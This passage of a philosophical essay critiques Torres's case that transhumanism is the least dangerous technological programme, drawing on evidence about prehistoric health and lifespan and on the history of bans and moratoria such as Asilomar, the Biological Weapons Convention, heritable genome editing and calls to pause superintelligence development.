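Adult height is one of the main measures of health in prehistory, because hunger and illness in childhood stunt growth. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review article, reports that studies since the 1980s have confirmed, with some exceptions, that height fell when people took up farming. The likely causes are famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements.

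However, height also depends on genes, and migrants brought farming to much of Europe. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to estimate how tall people's genes would have made them, and found that Europe's hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply with the transition to farming. Early farmers could therefore have been shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them without being less healthy.

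To separate genetic effects on height from other effects, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied 167 prehistoric Europeans whose remains provided both DNA and measurable bones. They predicted each person's height from the DNA and compared it with the height estimated from the skeleton. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.82 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers who preceded them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. When the researchers also adjusted for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, and the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance rose to 12 per cent. They consider this second adjustment an overcorrection because it partly counts the genetic effect twice, but they still advise caution.

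Their sample included only 23 hunter-gatherers, and the genetic scores explained just 8 per cent of the variation in height. Cox and colleagues had earlier studied 1,159 skeletons and found similar average heights in the last European hunter-gatherers and the first farmers. We can conclude at most that farming probably stunted growth somewhat in Europe.

The later skeletons are evidence against a decline that lasted until the twentieth century. Marciniak and colleagues found that, relative to the genetic predictions, people were 1.95 centimetres taller than the early farmers in the Copper Age, 2.70 centimetres taller in the Bronze Age and 3.27 centimetres taller in the Iron Age, which almost closes the original gap. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern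 Europe and also describe impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Cohen may still be right about the cities of early modern Europe. But if so, health fell, recovered and fell again, and we cannot blame the whole sequence on the adoption of farming.

Archaeologists also look for marks that childhood illness or hunger leaves on bones and teeth. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites research finding that the proportion of people in the Nile Basin with tooth enamel defects rose from about 40 to 70 per cent when farming began. But different marks can show opposite trends. Marciniak and colleagues found that porous lesions on the skull vault were less common in Bronze Age people (four of 17) than in early farmers (15 of 22), while enamel defects were more common (13 of 17, compared with seven of 25).

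Even a consistent rise in such marks would be ambiguous because of the osteological paradox. Lesions take time to form, so a child who dies of an infection within days leaves a clean skeleton, while one who survives a long illness may carry the mark for life. More lesions in a cemetery can therefore mean that more people fell ill, or that more of the sick survived. DeWitte, Beaumont and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood nutritional stress and later-life health outcomes in medieval England*, studied 275 skeletons from about 1000 to 1540 and found that people who had survived early hunger were resilient through adolescence and early adulthood, so evidence of hunger in a skeleton does not by itself identify someone who was frail at those ages.

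One way round the paradox is to look for the same marks in living people. In *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (2025), Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues examined scans of 375 Tsimane adults aged about 40 and over in the Bolivian Amazon. They found porous lesions in the eye sockets of 6 per cent and on the skull vault of 12 per cent. Those with eye-socket lesions had weaker immune systems on several measures and a higher risk of tuberculosis. But neither lesion predicted anaemia in adults, although archaeologists have long read both as signs of it. Cohen's skeletal evidence is therefore relevant to health, but some of it is weaker than it seemed in 1989.

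*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, suggests that early farmers may also have been smaller because their bodies diverted energy from growth to fighting disease and having more children. Farming populations grew, and if this explanation is right, farming allowed more people to live but made each of them somewhat less healthy. Whether that was a change for the worse depends on how we weigh the number of people against their quality of life.

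### How long people lived

Survival is easier to interpret than bone lesions. In *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, Gurven and Kaplan (2007) assembled the best available records of deaths in small-scale societies. Five of these societies, the !Kung, Ache, Agta, Hadza and Hiwi, were hunter-gatherers with little or no access to modern medicine. Others combined foraging with small-scale farming, and a third set, which they call acculturated, had recently taken up farming or gained some access to medicine and markets. For comparison, they included Sweden in the 1750s, which has unusually good early records.

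| Population | Life expectancy at birth | Reach age 15 | Reach age 45 | Commonest age of adult death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 21–37 | 57% | 36% | 68–76 |
| Forager-farmers | 21–42 | 64% | 39% | 75–78 |
| Acculturated hunter-gatherers | 21–50 | 67% | 53% | 74–78 |
| Sweden, 1751–59 | 34 | 60% | 43% | 72 |

These figures support Torres's complaint about how transhumanists picture the past. The Humanity+ website credits civilisation with freeing people from "life-expectancies of twenty years", which suggests that hardly anyone grew old. But the averages were low mainly because so many children died. A hunter-gatherer who reached 45 could expect to live about 20 more years, the same as a Swede of that age in the 1750s. Thousands of years of farming, metalworking and city-building had made little difference to how long people lived.

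Since then the difference has become very large. Average life expectancy has risen by almost three months a year for some 160 years, and Gurven and Kaplan attribute much of this to better sanitation, nutrition and public health. By 2000–05 the world average was 66. It could not have been that high if children had still died at the hunter-gatherer rate, with 43 per cent dying before 15. Even if all of those children had lived almost to 15, the survivors would have had to live to more than 104 on average.

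The gain also extends beyond the rich countries. The lowest national life expectancy in those years was 39, in Zambia, slightly higher than the 37 of the Ache, the longest-lived of the five hunter-gatherer groups. That margin is narrow, and the Tsimane forager-farmers had already reached 42. But most of the world's people live outside the West, so Western gains alone could not have produced a world average of 66.

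Because so many hunter-gatherer children died, Torres's claim that our ancestors lived "relatively healthy" lives best fits those who grew up. Hunter-gatherer parents needed to have three or four children, on average, for two to reach age 15. The reply that technology only treats problems it created has little force here, because infections and hunger killed children long before there was any industry.

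Some degenerative disease is surely due to modern diets and habits, but people who no longer die young of other causes must die of something later. Gurven and Kaplan suggest that this may be why the acculturated groups had a larger share of their deaths after 55. Many people who get heart disease at 75 would have died younger as hunter-gatherers, so curing them would not restore a lost state of health.

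Recent hunter-gatherers are an imperfect guide to prehistoric ones. Many have suffered from diseases brought by outsiders, which would make the past look worse than it was. But *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (2007) argues that the Hiwi, who had high rates of violence and adult death, may resemble Palaeolithic people more closely than the better-known groups do. Only 29 per cent of the Hiwi reached 45. Modern people would be no better off in this respect only if prehistoric hunter-gatherers had lived far longer than any hunter-gatherers in these records.

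Cohen warned that we have drawn our picture of history from its privileged classes. The warning still applies to how the gains arrived, since the world average can rise while whole peoples are destroyed. About 40 per cent of the Ache died within a decade of contact with outsiders, though those who later settled on reservations had a life expectancy of 50, up from 37 in the forest. Death rates among the Agta and the Yanomamo also rose after contact. In Brazil, 33 of 105 isolated indigenous groups died out between 1900 and 1957.

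Torres is more likely to be right about happiness. Torres cites the psychologist Gregg Jacobs, who traces much modern depression and anxiety to the difference between the world we live in and the one we evolved in. According to Hughes's summary of the anthropological argument, people before modern times were probably at least as happy as we are. Nobody measured their happiness, so this is hard to test. Danaher discusses a related objection to optimism, the "treadmill critique", according to which people get used to every improvement and are soon as dissatisfied as before. He replies that some goods, such as longer lives and fewer life-threatening illnesses, do not lose their value as people get used to them. Our chances of survival may well have improved greatly while our contentment has increased little or not at all.

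Torres's evidence is therefore strongest for the claims that life got worse in some respects after farming began and that technology brought no steady improvement for most of history. It does not support the claim that life is no better now, which one of Torres's own sources, the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven, rejects. Veenhoven agrees that farming brought a "historic dip" in the quality of life, but adds that industrial society "brought a change for the better", a remark that Torres quotes only in a note.

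The disagreement is about what counts as progress. Someone who compares early human life with life today will say that it has improved, but someone who considers how most people fared in between may agree with Cohen that civilisation did not, on the whole, improve their well-being before the twentieth century. Torres has to judge progress over the whole period, because recent gains in survival are too large to ignore when only the start and end are compared.

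### Progress and the case for transhumanism

Torres's central argument for transhumanism does not depend on whether technology has made human life better overall. It concerns only the dangers of different programmes from now on, so someone who believes in progress can accept both premises and reach the same conclusion.

People can believe in past progress and also fear the future. Joy, who wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology, wrote in the same article that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life". Danaher notes that several authors who celebrate the present also consider its success fragile and hard won.

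Transhumanism in general does not need a doctrine of progress either. The philosopher Russell Blackford, editor-in-chief of the journal that published Torres's paper, made this point earlier in Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, a reply to the theologian Ted Peters. Peters had argued that transhumanists must naively believe that things always get better. Blackford answered that they need only believe that technologies to enhance human capacities can be developed, and that they could expect those technologies to bring serious dangers. So Torres could have answered Young's charge of contradiction without denying that there has been any progress.

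The anti-progress claim removes a bad reason for agreeing with Torres. Many transhumanists trust future technology because they think technology has always improved human life. If farming made people sicker for thousands of years, that record is much less reassuring, and a new technology has to be judged by its likely effects. The historical argument adds the rule that this judgment must count the problems a technology will create along with those it will solve. Torres asks, for example, what the "global warming" of nanotechnology will be.

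The claim also makes a rival programme, comprehensive relinquishment, more attractive. Torres argues that hunter-gatherers lived well and that Kurzweil misrepresents the people who want to live like them, so Torres cannot reject relinquishment on the grounds that life before farming was nasty and brutish. Torres has to object instead to the suffering that returning to that life would cause.

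## The case that giving up technology is more dangerous

Whether transhumanism is the least dangerous course depends on Premise 2, the claim that each alternative would almost certainly raise the likelihood of self-annihilation more than transhumanism would. Torres relies mainly on the fear that bans would push dangerous research out of sight. Bans can backfire in this way, but only under particular conditions, and the history of bans and moratoria suggests those conditions are often absent.

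### Broad relinquishment

Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, also argued by elimination. In 2000 he considered building shields against the dangerous technologies, such as an immune system of nanomachines to protect the biosphere, and concluded that they would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threats. He also considered leaving Earth, which would abandon most people. He concluded that the only realistic course left was to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. Torres uses the same method but reaches the opposite conclusion, because each rules out the option the other chooses.

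Joy's precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them arms its enemies. Joy thought governments could verify a similar renunciation of GNR technologies if companies accepted inspection and scientists were willing to blow the whistle. But he admitted that this would be harder than monitoring nuclear weapons, because the military and commercial uses of the new technologies are hard to separate.

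The psychologist Chellis Glendinning would give up far more. Her *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990) calls for dismantling six classes of technology: nuclear, chemical, genetic engineering, electromagnetic, computers and television. She would keep community solar, wind and water power, organic farming and medicine, and techniques for resolving conflicts. Her first principle is that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology", and Torres also argues against the common belief that they are.

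Torres puts Joy and Glendinning in one category, but Joy objects to technologies that could destroy humanity, while Glendinning objects to those that damage lives, communities and nature. Her list therefore includes television, which isn't generally considered an extinction risk. An argument that her programme is unworkable may not apply to Joy's, since a world that gave up self-replicating machines but kept its computers would have much less to police.

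Walker's case against relinquishment, which Torres quotes at length, begins with the survival of knowledge. Walker argues that we could be completely immune from the dangers of genetic engineering only if we destroyed all of its tools and everything people know about it, and that it is hard to imagine how we would do so. This is true, but Joy's case doesn't require complete immunity. Premise 2 compares likelihoods, and a ban that left some danger could still leave less than the transhumanist programme would. Walker's point also applies only to technologies that already exist. Nobody in 2009 knew how to build a self-replicating nanomachine, for example, and a society can choose not to research how.

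Walker then compares relinquishment with the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. Prohibition failed partly because the knowledge and simple equipment needed for brewing were widely available, and Walker thinks the same two conditions now make biohacking possible. Yet Prohibition did reduce drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption first fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level and then recovered to 60 to 70 per cent. Some of what people drank was also more poisonous than before. Whether any ban makes people safer therefore depends on whether the reduction in the activity outweighs the added danger of what remains.

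Walker's remaining objection is that relinquishment would have to be global, and few countries with advanced genetic technology would "genetically disarm" without good assurances that the others would do the same. Walker calls this the usual disarmament impasse.

The severity of the impasse depends on what each country wants most. Suppose that two countries would each gain ten points if both gave up a technology, that a country giving it up alone would lose ten, and that a country keeping it would stay at zero whatever the other did. If *p* is the probability that the other country complies, giving the technology up has an expected value of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one half. Inspections that raised *p* above one half would end the impasse. But if each country would do best by keeping the technology while the other gave it up, assurances that the other would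 comply would not persuade either to give it up.

A government that understands the danger has little reason to want a pathogen that would kill its makers along with everyone else, so inspections are more likely to work for such a pathogen than for a profitable genetics industry with military uses. Walker's objection is therefore stronger against giving up whole fields than against giving up their most destructive products.

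### The underground argument

Torres builds on Walker's remark about brewing. Amateurs already experiment with DNA outside professional laboratories, and since the knowledge and equipment exist, Torres argues that a moratorium on the whole field "would only drive experimentation 'underground'". Banning nanotechnology would likewise produce a community of nanohackers. Torres suggests that an amateur working with such powerful technologies poses no less of a risk than professional scientists in a controlled laboratory.

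The total danger from laboratories depends on how many there are as well as on how dangerous each one is. Suppose that 10,000 regulated laboratories each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined chance of about 1 per cent a year. A ban closes all but 100 of them, and those 100 go into hiding and become 20 times as dangerous. The combined chance is then about 0.2 per cent a year, so the ban has removed four-fifths of the danger even though it made the remaining laboratories more dangerous.

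More generally, let *s* be the share of the work that continues in secret and *k* the factor by which secrecy multiplies its hazard. As long as the risks are small, a ban increases the total danger only if *s* × *k* is greater than 1. In the example, *s* is 0.01 and *k* is 20, so the product is only 0.2. At that value of *s*, *k* would have to exceed 100 for the ban to increase the danger. If about 65 per cent of the work continued, as drinking did in the later years of Prohibition, a *k* of just over 1.5 would be enough.

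These figures favour Torres because they compare the ban with today's level of activity. Premise 2 compares it with the transhumanist programme, which aims to accelerate GNR technologies. If that programme increased the number of equally safe laboratories from 10,000 to 50,000, each of the 100 secret laboratories would have to be more than 500 times as hazardous as one of those for the ban to be more dangerous.

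They are also generous in another way, because a ban is responsible only for the danger that secrecy adds. People who would defy a ban are probably more reckless than average, but they would be working in the field without one. Suppose that the 100 defiant laboratories were already 20 times as hazardous as the others when the work was legal. The total hazard would then be 9,900 + (100 × 20), or 11,900 units, before the ban and 2,000 after it. Even if going underground doubled the hazard of those 100, the total after the ban would be 4,000, still well below 11,900.

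The same goes for the biohackers. They appeared while genetic engineering was legal, so prohibition cannot have caused them, and a programme that made the technology cheaper and more widespread would presumably produce more of them. To support Premise 2, Torres would have to show that a ban would produce more amateurs, or more dangerous ones, than an accelerated legal industry would.

Illegal laboratories also depend on legal ones for trained staff, equipment and published results, and may not achieve much without them. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and university-trained scientists, tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but caused no known deaths, because it used a vaccine strain. The cult did kill people with sarin, a chemical weapon, so secret groups can still be dangerous. But the case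 shows that published knowledge and equipment anyone can buy are not enough by themselves to produce a working biological weapon.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock made a better version of the argument than Torres's when he debated Fukuyama in Prospect's *Biotechnology* (2002). He pointed out that thousands of laboratories could already select embryos, and warned that driving the practice out of sight would deprive everyone of early signs of medical or social problems. Secrecy adds danger because a hidden laboratory has every reason to conceal accidents that a regulated one would report and others would learn from. A ban on a whole field might also stop work on the vaccines and detectors that would protect people from whatever the hidden laboratories released. If losing those defences multiplied the danger by a further factor *d*, the ban would do harm whenever *s* × *k* × *d* exceeded 1. In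 the original example, *d* would have to be greater than five.

So the underground argument succeeds if much of the work would continue despite the ban, as with brewing, if hiding the work would make it far more dangerous, or if the ban would destroy much of our protection along with the danger. The argument is most plausible where one small malicious group could do as much harm as a whole industry. Closing thousands of careful laboratories would then remove little of the danger, and the loss of their defensive research could outweigh the gain. The argument is least plausible where the danger comes mainly from accidents or where the work needs large facilities that are hard to hide. Torres does not say which of these cases each GNR technology fits, and the argument does not justify "almost certainly".

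A government could reduce *s* by enforcing the ban more harshly, but that has its own dangers. Torres mentions in a note that Kurzweil worried a moratorium would require a totalitarian state, and Stock argued in Reason's *Go Ahead and Clone* that the policies needed to block such technologies would do far more harm than the technologies themselves. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as an example of governments using emergencies to strengthen their own authority. It also cites a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where executives had used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

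Cremer and Kemp do not conclude that we should avoid bans. Their example of excessive surveillance is Bostrom's later proposal for extensive monitoring and policing in a world where dangerous technologies have become easy to use. Letting GNR technologies spread may require watching anyone capable of misusing them, which could be more people than a ban would require watching. The political drawbacks of enforcement count against relinquishment only if transhumanism would need less policing, which Torres doesn't argue.

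### Steady-as-she-goes

Under steady-as-she-goes, we would keep engineering the world but leave human beings as they are. According to Torres, Fukuyama argues that political liberalism depends on an essence that all human beings share, which gives each of us inherent value and so justifies equal rights. Altering that essence would threaten equality. This is a moral and political concern, so Fukuyama's reason for the policy has little to do with extinction.

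Fukuyama's proposals are milder than the position Torres's paper names after him. In a talk on *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he said we should steer technology towards "aims that are clearly therapeutic" and away from redesigning people. His *Gene Regime* (2002) rejects both a free-for-all in biotechnology and "the attempt to ban wide swaths of future technology", though he would prohibit a few things outright, including reproductive cloning. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?*, he also thought that some social problems, including biotechnology, can only be addressed by formal government control, even though regulation is inefficient. He was arguing for a regulator with the power to refuse, whose decisions are easier to imagine enforcing than a worldwide ban on enhancement.

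Others have since defended the wider aim. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that people who plan for humanity's long-term future neglect its most obvious goal, "making sure that humanity remains human". Hoel would restrain the worst excesses of AI, genetic engineering and tampering with brains, so his version also restricts some world-engineering.

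Torres makes the underground argument against this programme too, and adds that people who had secretly enhanced themselves might be superior to the rest of us. It isn't clear why that would threaten human survival. A secret clinic that sharpens its patients' memories mainly endangers the patients, unlike a secret laboratory that breeds a lethal virus. The clinic would become an existential danger only if its patients were both much more capable than other people and hostile or careless. A reader who commented on The New Atlantis's piece about Walker doubted that anyone would engineer a significantly more intelligent human in the foreseeable future. Secret laboratories are unlikely to succeed at this if the best-funded ones cannot.

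Walker's stronger objection is that Fukuyama does not address dual use. Under steady-as-she-goes, peaceful world-engineering would go on creating the means to end civilisation. But transhumanists would also let world-engineering continue, so both programmes carry its danger, *W*. Steady-as-she-goes adds *U*, the danger from illegal person-engineering. Transhumanism adds *P*, the danger from legal person-engineering, and subtracts *B*, whatever protection enhanced people would provide. Steady-as-she-goes is therefore the more dangerous programme only if *W* + *U* > *W* + *P* − *B*, which simplifies to *U* + *B* > *P*.

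The dual-use risks of world-engineering are on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out. If secret enhancement is a minor danger, the comparison depends on whether enhanced people would reduce the danger to us by more than creating them would add to it. In that case, Torres cannot rule out steady-as-she-goes without relying on posthumans as a remedy.

### Comprehensive relinquishment

Primitivists propose giving up the most technology. Their best-known advocate was Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995 and threatened more bombings to get his manifesto published. Kaczynski accepted small-scale technologies that a community can use without outside help, but wanted to destroy those that depend on large organisations. Torres also draws on the anarcho-primitivist writer John Zerzan, who attacks the belief that life before civilisation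 was miserable, calling it "Hobbesian ideology".

Some of Kaczynski's reasons for opposing technology were about existential risk. His list of the problems it causes, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Neo Luddism*, includes nuclear weapons, biotechnological disaster and the replacement of humans by intelligent machines. Torres worries about the same things. A primitivist can therefore claim to offer the most thorough solution to Torres's problem, so anyone replying needs to explain why that solution would not work.

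Torres replies that a return to foraging would bring on all the famines that technology has postponed at once, because technological retreat happens only "when an entire society collapses", as the French sociologist Jacques Ellul put it. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* gives the population 10,000 years ago as about five million. More than eight billion people are alive now. If the planet could again support only five million foragers, more than 99.9 per cent of humanity would have to disappear.

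Kaczynski argued that the transition would still cause less suffering than the GNR revolution. Torres finds deliberately causing it too repugnant. Few readers will disagree, but this judgment is about suffering, while Premise 2 is about the likelihood of self-annihilation. Torres even describes the increase in suffering as "transitory", which leaves open what would happen to the survivors.

Foragers might be relatively safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' strictest upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes was about 0.01 per cent a century, based on the survival of people who lived much as the primitivists want to live. Without laboratories or arsenals, foragers would have no obvious means of destroying their own species. Comprehensive relinquishment could well be the safest of the four programmes if we consider only the risk of self-annihilation and assume that the transition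 succeeds.

Torres could fill this gap by arguing that the transition itself might cause extinction. Governments with nuclear weapons would not give up power peacefully, and a collapse on that scale would leave reactors, arsenals and stores of pathogens unattended. Walker's impasse would also be at its worst, since a single country that kept its industry could dominate all those that had given theirs up. The change might not last either, because people invented farming independently in several parts of the world and could do so again. These arguments are plausible, and together they might show that *attempting* comprehensive relinquishment is more dangerous than transhumanism. But Torres mentions none of them as a reason for ruling this programme out, so Premise 2 remains unproven for it.

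The gap is harder to see in Walker's original argument, because Walker writes about technologies with "civilization ending purposes". If the measure is whether civilisation survives, primitivism fails immediately, since primitivists want civilisation to end. Torres changed the measure to self-annihilation, which people without a civilisation could avoid.

Torres could repair the argument by adding a moral condition, so that it recommends the least dangerous programme we could decently carry out. Most people would accept that condition. But the conclusion would no longer follow from a comparison of risks alone, and critics could use the same condition against transhumanism. Fukuyama, for instance, rejects person-engineering because he thinks it would undermine equal rights.

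### Programmes missing from the list

Most actual proposals are narrower than any of the three programmes that Torres rules out. In a note, Torres acknowledges "a continuum of relinquishment" and gives the example of Kurzweil, who favoured a "fine-grained" version. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) had replied to Joy that self-replicating technologies would inevitably be developed and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

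A government could ban the construction of lethal pathogens and leave the rest of genetics alone. It could license laboratories instead of closing them, postpone an experiment until it had a way to contain the result, or try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. It could also permit memory drugs and forbid heritable changes to embryos. The argument that bans drive research underground has much less force against these policies, because scientists who can do most of what they want legally have less reason to hide. Legal researchers would also keep training staff, developing defences and noticing when something was wrong.

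A transhumanist could support many of these restrictions, and Torres does want the enhancement technologies pursued cautiously. But if the restrictions are part of the transhumanist programme, the programme covers so much that choosing it gives little guidance about what to allow. If they are alternatives to it, Torres has not compared transhumanism with them and so cannot claim that it is safest.

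### The record of bans and moratoria

The historical cases are mostly narrow restrictions too. They cannot show whether the world could give up all of genetics, but they give some evidence of when restraint holds and whether it drives work underground.

Biologists imposed the best-known moratorium on themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses. No one is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under rules that required stronger containment for more dangerous experiments.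 The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared.

Several things made this success easy. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the scientists knew one another, and the pause lasted months, so nobody had to give up the technology permanently. Still, no underground appeared, even though the knowledge and the equipment existed. Torres's two "necessary conditions" are not sufficient, because people also need a reason to defy a ban.

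Biological weapons are a harder case. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling them, opened for signature in 1972 but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

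This case shows both Walker's impasse and Torres's underground. A government cheated because it did not trust its rival and no one could check, and secrecy made an accident worse by hiding its cause from the people who needed treatment. But the treaty did not create the programme, which was already secret before 1972. Without a treaty, the Americans might have resumed their own programme and other countries might have followed, so we do not know that the world would have been safer. Biberman and Moreno (2024) write in *How to Avoid a Genetic Arms Race* that biological warfare has been "largely abandoned for decades", although they fear that gene editing is now creating new capabilities for it. The case suggests that a ban without inspections can reduce the number of weapons programmes but still fail to stop the largest one. Such a ban may not be enough against a danger that a single programme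 could cause.

Cremer and Kemp offer another military example. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to try to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply routes. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of environmental modification, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research. The technique's unreliability may have helped, since governments find it easier to give up weapons that don't work well.

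The experience with heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants can inherit, is closer to what Torres had in mind. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had hidden the work from most of his profession, and a Chinese court later found that he had forged ethical approval. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. This was person-engineering in near secrecy, and open review would not have allowed science this poor.

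It did not start a wave of secret births, however. Leading scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, the court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China strengthened its law. In a 2020 survey, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions. Apart from a third child from He's own experiment, no further birth had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. The pressure that did build up came openly, from several American start-ups that announced in 2025 that they wanted to make embryo editing safe enough to use. Some secret cases may have gone undetected, so this record probably makes bans look somewhat more effective than they are.

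Mirror bacteria are the purest example of relinquishment, because nobody has made one. A mirror bacterium would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life. Its proteins, for example, would use right-handed amino acids, while ours use almost entirely left-handed ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might also escape the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody try to create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards creating one. They thought this was at least a decade away, and scientists have since been discussing which of the earlier steps to rule out.

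Walker's point about surviving knowledge doesn't apply here, because the crucial knowledge does not exist yet. The disarmament impasse is also weak, because an army has little use for a bacterium that could kill its own country's people and crops. A secret group would also have to make scientific advances that the whole field of open research has not made. It is too early to say whether the restraint will last, but it does show that the people best placed to build a dangerous technology can turn against it before they succeed, as Joy hoped they would. Torres leaves out this possibility.

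These cases suggest that restraint lasts longest when it is narrow, few people can do the work, and those people would gain little from success. It is weakest when a government believes a rival is going ahead and has no way to check.

### Superintelligence and the reply that others will build it

AI meets only some of these conditions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. None of the leading developers did. In October 2025 the institute published a broader statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and wide scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000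 people signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Developers who share the fear commonly reply that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for cautious companies to lead than for careless ones to do so. As of late 2026, no such prohibition is in force, and the leading companies are still training and releasing stronger systems.

The developers' reply applies Walker's impasse to companies, and the underground argument adds little to it for now. Training the most advanced systems takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few manufacturers can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A hidden group could not easily match that, although it will become easier as better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same results. The more serious obstacle to stopping is that companies and governments expect one another to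 continue. Inspections of chips and data centres might be enough to change what they do if they would all prefer that everyone stopped, but no assurance from rivals would stop any that would rather win the race. Either way, a developer that predicts others will continue helps to make that true by continuing itself.

### Is the technology coming anyway?

Stock told Fukuyama that "No laws will stop this", and Kurzweil told Joy much the same. Torres writes that humanity can no longer turn back. Cremer and Kemp see this thinking as a fault of existential risk studies in general. They accuse the field's most influential school, which they call the techno-utopian approach, of assuming technological determinism, the view that technology advances along a more or less fixed path whatever people decide.

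Some of the writers Cremer and Kemp criticise hold a subtler view, that economic and military competition selects for whatever technology gives an advantage. Others think only that stopping a technology is too difficult to be worth the effort. Cremer and Kemp answer that all three groups still dismiss bans without a proper analysis. They suspect that values play a part too, since a successful permanent ban could itself count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and people who accept that definition have little reason to study how to achieve one.

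As further evidence against determinism, Cremer and Kemp point out that people used glass and steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before finding practical uses for them. When factories first used steam engines, they were less efficient than water power and broke down more often. Cremer and Kemp argue that factory owners adopted steam anyway because it let them build in towns, where there were plenty of desperate workers. These examples show that social conditions affect which technologies people adopt and when. They are weaker evidence that a society can refuse a technology for good, since steam engines eventually spread.

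Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, as long as research continues, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. He reasons that directing money elsewhere only delays a capability, because general improvements in instruments and understanding eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough, or someone reaches the same capability indirectly. If he is right, a ban on one field would eventually fail as long as neighbouring fields continued, because their progress would keep making the forbidden step easier.

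Bostrom does not present the conjecture as certain. It would be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people could develop a technology but never did. He rejects strong determinism and accepts that the Industrial Revolution might have happened at another time and place, or not at all. The conjecture does not specify how long a capability will take to arrive, and it does not apply to comprehensive relinquishment, which would stop development.

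Timing matters a good deal to Torres's argument. Bostrom says that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on the laws and culture in place when people start using them, and on what people choose to do, and that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. So even a ban that is bound to fail eventually could make self-annihilation less likely, if people use the delay to prepare. Delay would give us more years but no better chance of surviving a technology if it were certain to arrive and equally dangerous whenever it did.

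## The case that enhanced people would be better at surviving

Transhumanism could be the least dangerous course, even if bans are safer than Torres thinks, if enhanced people would protect the rest of us well enough. The comparison with steady-as-she-goes, which forbids person-engineering, depends mainly on whether they would. Walker expects posthumans to be smarter and kinder than we are. Torres puts more weight on their ability to understand dangers that we cannot.

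### Stupidity and viciousness

In a passage Torres quotes, Walker reduces our fears about misusing new technology to fears about "stupidity or viciousness". Stupid people cause catastrophes by accident and vicious people on purpose, so the best leaders in dangerous times would be the brightest and most virtuous. Walker takes these to be posthumans. In the extract First Things reprints, Walker assumes that intelligence and virtue both have deep biological roots, so altering our biology could improve them.

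Cleverer beings might also do more harm. Walker replies that posthumans "probably won't have much more capacity for evil than we have", or than we will soon have, because extra power cannot make things much worse once people can destroy civilisation.

That answer addresses how bad a disaster could be, but not how likely one is. Someone who knows ten ways to end civilisation is more likely to succeed than someone who knows one. Walker's limit is also only the end of civilisation, while Torres is concerned with extinction, which is worse. The political scientist Charles Rubin, who wrote the commentary on Walker in The New Atlantis, doubts that we are near any limit. He expects neuroscience to create new kinds of pain and degradation, and notes that some transhumanists want to remake nature itself.

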